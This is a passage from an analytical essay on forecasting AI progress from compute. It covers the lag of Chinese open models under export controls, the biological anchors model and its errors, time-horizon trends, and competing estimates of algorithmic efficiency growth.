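| Overall capability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
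| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Open-weight and closed models | About 7 months |

The shortage of chips would be expected to cause a lag, but four to seven months is a small one. The frontier gains 0.55 a year, or 0.18 in four months and 0.32 in seven. At the average k from Ho and colleagues, a developer with equally good methods would fall that far behind with 3 to 7 times less training compute. V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 used 11 to 16 times less than GPT-5, and the gap in chip production is far larger.

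The lag also hasn't clearly grown under the controls. On the ECI, it went from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. On AISI's hacking tests, it was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk to 4 to 7 months. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

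### Why the export controls are an imperfect test

One difficulty is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. A Chinese developer that distils an American model benefits from compute that doesn't appear in its own training figures. It might then stay a few months behind the leader almost regardless of how many chips it had, and it would slow down if the leader did. A short lag would therefore be compatible with compute being very important, as long as the leader's compute is counted. Distillation can also happen within one company. Ho and colleagues think that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case some of the compute from GPT-4.5's disappointing training run helped produce o3.

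Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the export controls removed. Chinese developers could use chips they bought before a ban, rent chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Some developers claim to manage without Western chips. The delivery company Meituan, for example, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's hardware.

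Release dates make the comparison even less precise. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, a delay as long as the average lag on the ECI. American companies also keep some of their best models private. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short. Another is that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones.

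Relaxing the controls would be a clearer test than imposing them has been. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article that argues against relaxing them, calculates that selling China three million H200s, an improved version of the H100, in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back, their lag should shrink noticeably within a year or two of such a sale. If the lag stayed the same, that would be good evidence for the skeptic.

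### Getting in and getting ahead

Compute could be an *entry condition*, meaning that a group needs a certain amount to build a leading model at all. It could also determine how the groups with enough compute rank against each other. The evidence for an entry condition is much better.

The developers at the top of the ECI are all among the heaviest users of compute. Five companies used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. Part of the link between compute and ECI rank exists because successful developers can afford more chips. But no group with only a university's hardware has produced a model that competes with those of the top developers.

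The formula from Ho and colleagues shows why compute could be a good way to distinguish these companies from everyone else but a poor way to rank them. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. If both used the same methods and put the same share into training, OpenAI's lead would be about 0.17, or four months of progress at the frontier. The difference in efficiency between GPT-5 and Grok 4 has almost three times that effect, so better methods can easily reverse the order. A laboratory with eight H100s has about 200,000 times less compute than OpenAI, which the formula converts to a deficit of about 2, or twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This extrapolates far beyond the models the formula was fitted to, but even the 60-fold efficiency advantage that Mertens and colleagues estimated for Microsoft over small developers would make up only a third of the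 deficit.

A company can get close to the frontier with less compute than the five companies own. DeepSeek and Moonshot came within months of it using a fifth to a quarter as much training compute as the original GPT-4, although they may have needed other companies' models to do so. Having enough compute also doesn't guarantee a competitive model, as Meta found with Behemoth.

A forecaster should therefore react very differently to news of compute growth that sounds similar. A leading developer that doubles its compute relative to its rivals gains about two and a half months on them under the same formula. A group that goes from a thousand chips to a hundred thousand gains about seventeen months, which could make it competitive for the first time.

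## How forecasts built on compute have turned out

Forecasters have used compute trends to predict both how much compute future training runs will use and how capable AI systems will become. A forecaster can be right about compute and badly wrong about capabilities. Enough time has passed since OpenAI's 2018 chart to check forecasts of both kinds.

### Forecasts of compute

In 2018 Greg Brockman told a US congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the growth in training compute to continue for another five years using proven hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. Based on his cost figures, companies could afford to keep up with the trend for about four years and the US government for five or six.

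Carey was right that the pace couldn't last. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, near the end of Brockman's five years. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used in 2017. If compute had doubled every 3.5 months, the largest run would have used more than 300,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

But growth in compute fell behind the trend long before anyone reached Carey's spending limits. In early 2021, Alex Lyzhov added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the largest training run had grown by less than one doubling since 2018, compared with around ten doublings in the three years before. Returning to the trend line would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute. Lyzhov estimated that this would cost $0.2 to $1.5 billion, far below Carey's limit of $20 billion for a company.

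AlphaGo Zero made the stall look worse than it was. Missing more than nine doublings should have left a gap of over 500-fold, but Lyzhov reported a gap of only 100-fold, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero was already well above the trend line. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its own trend because most of their training compute went into simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

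Growth then resumed. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, and training Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2025, an increase of more than 1,500-fold in five years, or over fourfold a year. Epoch AI finds a similar rate of 4.4-fold a year for AI models since 2010, and attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

The next table shows what a forecaster would have predicted for Grok 4's release date by extending each trend published by 2022.

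| Trend extended to July 2025 | Predicted training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's doubling every 3.5 months, from AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 30,000 times too high |
| Lyzhov's one doubling in three years, from GPT-3 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 500 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues' rate for very large systems (9.9 months), from GPT-3 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 times too low |
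| Sevilla and colleagues' rate for all milestone systems (5.7 months), from GPT-3 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About right |

Compute was therefore predictable, but only for someone who picked the right trend, which was the one drawn from the largest sample and the longest period. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat very large systems separately, which would have given a much worse prediction.

Carey's question about money still applies, but at a later date. Lyzhov put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 to $12 million. John Crox, who updated a well-known AI forecast in 2025, estimates that companies' spending grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from $10 million in 2020, a single training run would cost $20 billion in 2028 and $200 billion around 2031. Crox thinks the current pace can last only until about 2030.

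Limits on training time may slow the growth of training compute before limits on money do. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. At this rate, runs will reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so growth could then slow unless developers use more chips at once.

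### The biological anchors model

To predict capability, a forecaster must also know what a given amount of compute can do. The most influential attempt is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She wanted to date *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). In outline, it has five steps:

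1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much computation when it runs.
3. Lower this requirement each year, because methods improve.
4. Estimate the largest training run that anyone could afford each year, from the growth in spending and the falling price of computation.
5. Find the year in which the affordable run is as large as the requirement.

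Step 2 has no single answer. It depends partly on how far ahead the AI system must plan, since a network that learns from year-long tasks needs far more compute per attempt than one that learns from tasks lasting seconds. Cotra did the calculation for tasks lasting seconds, weeks and years. She also included different kinds of anchors, such as all the computation that animal brains did during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. She then weighted the anchors and combined them.

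Her middle estimate was about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the number of years needed to reach it is again twelve divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year.

Cotra let the growth rates vary over time, but this simple version still shows which inputs matter. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold error in the requirement changes the date by two and a half years. This is why the strangest anchors had little effect on the forecast. According to Alexander, keeping only the anchor based on the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the result. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it affects all twelve orders of magnitude.

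### What went wrong with the inputs

Cotra's median date was 2053. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) praises most of her reasoning but judges the date about twenty years too late. Her inputs are easier to check than her date, because the event she forecast hasn't happened. Alexander therefore compares the date with current opinion, which mostly ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

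Alexander cites Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, as compute grew 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. He attributes the difference mainly to efficiency, which grew 200% a year when they had expected about 30%.

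The forecast figure of 3.6 looks like a mistake, because it is also the measured growth of compute alone. Crox gives about 2.5-fold a year for effective compute in Davidson's original model. That rate also fits Cotra's date better. Starting from 2020, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years at 2.5-fold growth, ending in 2050, but only 22 years at 3.6-fold, ending in 2042.

The choice between these figures affects how much of the error came from compute:

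| Growth rates used | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude, if the forecast was 2.5-fold | Years, if the forecast was 3.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 30 | 22 |
| Only efficiency corrected | 16 | 13 |
| Only compute corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Both corrected | 12 | 12 |

In the right-hand column, correcting efficiency almost solves the problem, as Alexander says. In the other column, which is probably the correct one, the two errors are of similar size. A forecaster who had known in 2020 how fast compute would grow would have moved the date twelve years closer. That is a large change from data that would be useless if the strong skeptical claim were true, although she would also have needed Cotra's assumptions about how much compute is enough.

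Cotra and Davidson underestimated growth in compute mostly because they had not allowed for longer training runs. Dividing the forecast of 2.5 by the 1.3 for efficiency gives 1.9-fold yearly growth in compute. Epoch AI breaks the actual growth since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training (1.53-fold). The first two together give 2.4-fold growth, not far above the forecast 1.9.

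Cotra's estimate of efficiency growth was wrong because she had little evidence. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI.

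Using 68% would have shortened the wait in the example from 30 years to 24, which is still double the 12 years that the measured rates give. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while leading developers were working on much harder tasks. He reports that measured efficiency growth can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

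The two errors may also be connected. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs. If they are right, efficiency grew faster than Cotra expected partly because compute also grew faster than she expected.

### Could a new paradigm make the sum irrelevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected a paradigm change to make the calculation irrelevant. Such a change would not act like a multiplier on compute. Alexander compares it to aviation, where nobody could build an aeroplane at any realistic price in 1900 but people could in 1920.

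Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. He used her model as one input into his views on timing, not as a description of how people would build transformative AI. Davidson is more open about his own model's limits. In his report for the same organization, he assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches. This assumption makes his calculation possible but doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection.

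Alexander replies that no such change had happened by 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held, and he counts only two breaks in the trends. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when models started to use more inference compute. He considers the second break too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

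A critic of Alexander's defence argued in 2026 that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT models used about a hundred times as much training compute as their predecessors, but GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress continued without the growth in training compute that Cotra's model tracks. One commenter replied that the benefit of inference compute was largely a one-off, because using it heavily soon costs more than hiring people to do the work.

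Both sides are partly right, because a new method can upset a short forecast more easily than a long one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance tenfold. At the growth rates Crox used, that saving equals about one year of growth. A one-year shift is enough to make a forecast of which model will lead next spring wrong, as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed, but it barely changes a forecast that covers decades. A new method that cut the compute needed by a factor of a million would make the long forecast wrong too. None has appeared in six years, but that is only modest evidence that none will.

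Yudkowsky also had an argument for earlier dates that did not depend on a new paradigm. If current methods would take until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would probably find better ones first, and if current methods worked sooner, the date would be early anyway. Alexander accepts that this was basically right, although so far current methods have advanced faster than expected.

The same critic objects to averaging the anchors. Combining estimates reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but the computation done by nematodes may have nothing to do with what AI needs. An economist who predicts normal growth, but also gives a 10% chance to the end of the world and 10% to gifts from aliens, isn't credible just because the extremes cancel out. This is a good reason to distrust the model's precision, but a weaker reason to distrust its date, which hardly changes when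 the odd anchors are removed.

### A result that hangs on one or two numbers

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's long report rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the report's efficiency forecast also deserved little trust because it relied on one paper about image recognition.

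Alexander rejects the point about Moore's law because he thinks developers are on course to reach AGI before the law breaks down. But he agrees that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its author barely examined. In the worked example, for instance, changing efficiency growth from 30% to 200% a year moves the date by fourteen years, with compute growth left at 1.9-fold.

A forecaster can account for uncertainty in growth rates by using a range for each one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using a single fixed value for each rate, which made it overconfident. She had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Allowing for efficiency growth anywhere between 30% and 200% would have given those early dates much more weight.

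A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that social pressure may have largely settled the date before Cotra did the calculation. If so, a higher efficiency figure might only have led her to adjust something else until the answer looked reasonable again. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which simply raised efficiency growth, and attributed them mostly to further thought and discussion. Alexander replies that she had little freedom over the efficiency figure because only one suitable study existed. If the commenter is right, better data on compute or efficiency would have changed the published forecast less than the arithmetic implies.

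### The corrected date is also a forecast

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's growth rates. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and reaching 2030 required further changes.

Crox also lowered the requirement, from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP, measured by the methods of 2022. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with 2.5% as his central figure. He then worked upwards from those systems, given Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Crox then ran scenarios with different assumptions about future growth, which gave dates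 from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

A rough judgement about what AI systems could already do therefore moved the date more than all the new data on compute and efficiency. This is expected under the weak skeptical claim, because growth rates can't give a date until someone estimates the level that must be reached.

The predicted date of 2030 is still untested. Many people now expect a similar date, but many of them have looked at the same growth rates, so their agreement adds little evidence. Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI systems can automate every task by the end of 2026, will be the first that can be tested.

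### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues, who predicted that slower compute growth would delay month-long tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, don't need to guess how much compute AGI takes. Their central equation is

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

They estimate γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer.

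Halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon only if γ stays the same as models grow. To test this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation within each set of results, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. They don't consider this decisive because they had only two families, inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and saw some levelling off among the largest models.

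They calculated past compute by estimating OpenAI's spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data and converting the dollars into FLOP. They based future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate.

The delays get longer for more distant milestones. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2028, so that the horizon also grows half as fast. A milestone due at the start of 2029 would then arrive one year late, in 2030, and a milestone due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late, in 2036. Reaching 80% reliability on a task takes longer than reaching 50%, which is why the delay for month-long tasks is seven years at 80% reliability and four years at 50%.

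The 2029 baseline matches a calculation by METR, the research organisation that developed the time-horizon measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and uses a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a horizon of one month of work would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. METR warns that such forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting point. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be seven months later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would be almost five years later.

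METR's researchers expect a smaller effect from compute limits than Whitfill and colleagues do. The METR researchers think companies will partly make up for scarce compute by investing more in better methods. They also expect AI systems to take over a substantial share of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues exclude both effects from their main model by assuming that compute is the only limit on the search for better methods.

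Whitfill and colleagues' use of total R&D compute causes another problem. The total is a reliable stand-in if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, or if training takes a particular share of the total, about half by their figures. They find both conditions plausible, but elsewhere in the paper they assume that training takes only a tenth. The forecast therefore depends on training and experimental compute growing at the same rate. They probably did not in 2025, because GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's total R&D compute rose.

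Until compute growth changes, the forecast gives the same dates as extending the trend, so it can't be checked. Whitfill and colleagues expect a slowdown to affect efficiency within months, not counting the time companies need to train and release new models. If OpenAI's compute growth drops in 2028 as projected, time horizons should be clearly below the old trend by about 2030. If they are still on it, either finding better methods takes less compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume, or AI systems have begun to find them.

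## Measures that could serve better than compute totals

Forecasters who distrust compute totals still need something to forecast from, and the alternatives have weaknesses of their own. Four tests help in comparing them:

- *Causal link:* raising the indicator should raise capability.
- *Measurement:* outsiders should be able to measure the indicator accurately.
- *Stability:* a given change in the indicator should go with about the same change in capability from one year to the next.
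- *Visibility:* forecasters should be able to see the indicator move before the capability arrives.

An indicator can be useful without passing all four. The causal link matters most when conditions are about to change.

Compute has the best evidence of a causal link, because researchers have varied it while keeping everything else fixed. It does worse on stability. Mertens and colleagues found that the return to compute was 40% lower among the larger models of major developers than across their whole sample, and reasoning techniques have since changed that return again. Outsiders can measure hardware fairly well, but the leading developers keep their training compute secret.

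The great advantage of compute is that it is easy to observe, since a large data centre takes years to plan and build and is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* says the institute tracks these projects with satellite images and building permits, and calls construction an early, concrete signal of how quickly AI developers' capacity is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, companies can build a gigawatt site in two years or less. OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, and projects under way should take it past 9 gigawatts by 2029. Some of these plans may be delayed or fail, but a forecaster in 2026 can already say a good deal about the hardware of 2028.

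### Extending the capability trend

The simplest alternative is to extend the trend in what AI systems can do, ignoring the inputs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September 2026 with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach about 180 in September 2027.

A single score hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone forecasting the automation of programming should extrapolate the software engineering trend.

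METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, hours of skilled work, but its growth rate depends on the period measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports doubling times based on METR's updated set of tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223), but every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161).

In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If we count from the model's release in April 2026, the horizon would reach a month by mid-2027 at the faster rate and by early 2028 at the slower one. Both dates are about two years earlier than METR originally calculated.

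METR can't easily raise this ceiling, because it needs people to complete the long tasks first. Tadepalli reports that of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only five have a length measured from successful human attempts. The longest measured length is 18.5 hours. For the other long tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need.

The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR rates each task on sixteen kinds of "messiness". The average task has 3.2, and none has more than eight. A model with a 16-hour horizon on these tasks may therefore have a much shorter one on ordinary office work.

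The ECI has no fixed ceiling, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models improve. But Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them.

They also found a way to convert capability C on their scale into a time horizon in minutes:

horizon = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

This formula explained 85% of the variation in METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. At the frontier's usual growth of 0.55 units a year, it implies that horizons double about every four months, close to METR's rate since 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

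Extending their trend gives a capability of 4.4 by October 2028, which they equate to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30. They seem to mean weeks of 168 hours. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is eleven weeks of continuous work, or most of a year at 40 hours a week. The forecast horizon is therefore much longer in working time than "17 weeks" suggests.

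Such forecasts fail when the causes of progress change. Extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A later Epoch AI report found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

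Capability data can at least reveal a change in the pace of progress soon after it happens. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, Ho and colleagues could detect the change within two to three months if the data were only moderately noisy. But their method produced false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. The real increase in speed in 2024 was 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

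Because capability trends measure the outcome itself, they can't warn anyone that chips or money are about to run short.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

Cotra's forecast went wrong partly because she had so little evidence on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have since produced many more estimates, but these differ widely.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The simpler one is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and draw a line through them. The slope gives the yearly reduction in compute. The other way is to fit an equation that relates compute, capability and release date across many models.

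Ho and colleagues took the second approach, using their equation C = k × ln F + b. If b, the quality of the method, rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

e<sup>Δb / k</sup>

Ho and colleagues' averages of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k give a compute saving of about sixfold a year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold saving, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

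The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, who drew lines at many capability levels in 2025. His median was 16-fold a year and his average almost 60-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
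| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× (median), almost 60× (average) | 2× to 200× around his own best guess of 20× |
| Ho's 2026 review | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Part of the spread is noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million, in a year. Even without Grok 4, Scher's results at different capability levels ranged from 1.2-fold to about 19,000-fold. A few such extremes raise the average a lot but hardly affect the median, which is why his average and median are so far apart.

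The choice of starting model also affects the results. In an online discussion of Scher's work, a critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the results. Their developers were widely thought to have compensated for weaker methods with huge amounts of compute, so a trend line that starts with either model partly measures how quickly others improved on those methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell from about 58-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

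The critic still expected estimates like Scher's to be too high, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. Yet the two gave similar forecasts. The critic predicted that by September 2026 a model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released a year earlier, with about one-thirteenth of the training compute, and Scher thought this quite likely. The prediction is now hard to check because it uses the Artificial Analysis index, whose scale must have changed since 2025. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 that year, but the best model of June 2026 scored only 60.

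The equations also rest on doubtful assumptions. Ho's 2024 study treated all developers as equally efficient at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### What counts as efficiency

Researchers also disagree about which improvements to include. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly saving implies a million-fold difference in efficiency. Ho doubts that changes in network design explain so much. He thinks that better data accounts for much of the difference, and that some of the rest came from innovations that help more as training runs grow.

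Distillation can make the saving look larger than it was. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't exist. Distillation lets developers copy an existing ability with little compute, but it doesn't show that they could reach a new one with so little.

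*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from February 2026, separates several sources of algorithmic progress in language models. Its author, who claims no expertise in training them, estimates that changes to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer and well-chosen settings, have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The essay attributes other gains to better data, longer inputs and software tuned to particular chips. It treats some changes, such as the training that produces reasoning models, as too different in kind to express as a reduction in compute.

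As a check, the essay compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. The author suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning software to the chips for 2.5 and better training text for 8. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the total suggests that at GPT-2's small scale, even a large improvement in data doesn't bring the gain close to tenfold a year.

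The essay also warns against counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed. When it buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at only 40% of peak, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. A forecaster who has already assumed 60% of peak speed for the new chips, and then multiplies compute by that gain, will overestimate effective compute by 50%.

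The estimates of threefold and sixtyfold therefore measure partly different things. A forecaster should use a rate that includes distillation when predicting how soon a small company will match today's best model, but predicting the next record requires a rate that doesn't depend on copying a better model.

Efficiency clearly affects capability, but outsiders can't measure it until models are released, because they calculate it as the part of past progress that compute doesn't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore becomes an error in their efficiency estimates. Developers can measure efficiency earlier by testing a method in their own experiments, but they rarely publish the results.

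### How much a better efficiency figure would help

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, argues for measuring efficiency despite these problems. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating without growth in compute or human staff, a scenario he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion.

In his model, AI research consists of many tasks that all need doing. AI systems can do some share of these tasks, and they get a certain amount of work done per unit of inference compute. If they work ever more efficiently but some tasks still need people, those people become the bottleneck. If they can do more tasks but not more work, the same compute just spreads over more tasks. Good ideas also become harder to find, so research effort has to keep rising. Progress accelerates only if two ratios are both above 1:

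- efficiency: g<sub>E</sub> / g<sub>R</sub>
- capability: q × s × g<sub>H</sub> / ((1 − σ) × g<sub>R</sub>)

Here g<sub>E</sub>, g<sub>R</sub> and g<sub>H</sub> are the growth rates of efficiency, research staff and the time horizon. s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software, σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and q converts a longer horizon into a larger share of automated work. Tadepalli's central value for q implies that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that people still have to do, an estimate based on only fifteen tasks longer than four hours.

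With his central figures, the efficiency ratio is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45. (A growth rate of 0.92 means growing about 2.5-fold a year, and 0.86 means about 2.4-fold.) He then drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from the ranges he considered plausible. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the combinations, but he warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration.

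Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency and the other inputs, so removing it would require knowing all six inputs. Acceleration occurred in none of the input combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

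This result concerns one outcome in one model. Tadepalli holds compute fixed and leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. He therefore didn't compare compute growth with the other inputs, and the 45% doesn't show that efficiency data are more useful than compute data for predicting next year's models.

Tadepalli also needs a measure of how much work a model does per unit of inference compute. One option is to use prices. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but this decline partly reflects cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. Tadepalli's main source removes the hardware gains from the prices of open models and finds that the remaining decline is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

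He gives that source half the weight and divides the rest equally among three estimates from training. One of these, just 9% a year, counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. Dropping it from the weighted average would raise the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 1.26. Using Ho's best guess for training efficiency, a tenfold improvement a year, would give a ratio of 2.7, although training and inference efficiency may improve at different speeds. Because the threshold is 1, the choice of sources matters a great deal.

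### Dividing compute by use

Compute totals become more informative when a forecaster knows how companies divide their chips among final training runs, experiments, reinforcement learning and inference.

Suppose a company quadruples its compute while the share that serves customers rises from half to three quarters. A forecaster who looked only at the total would see fourfold growth, although the compute for research and training had only doubled.

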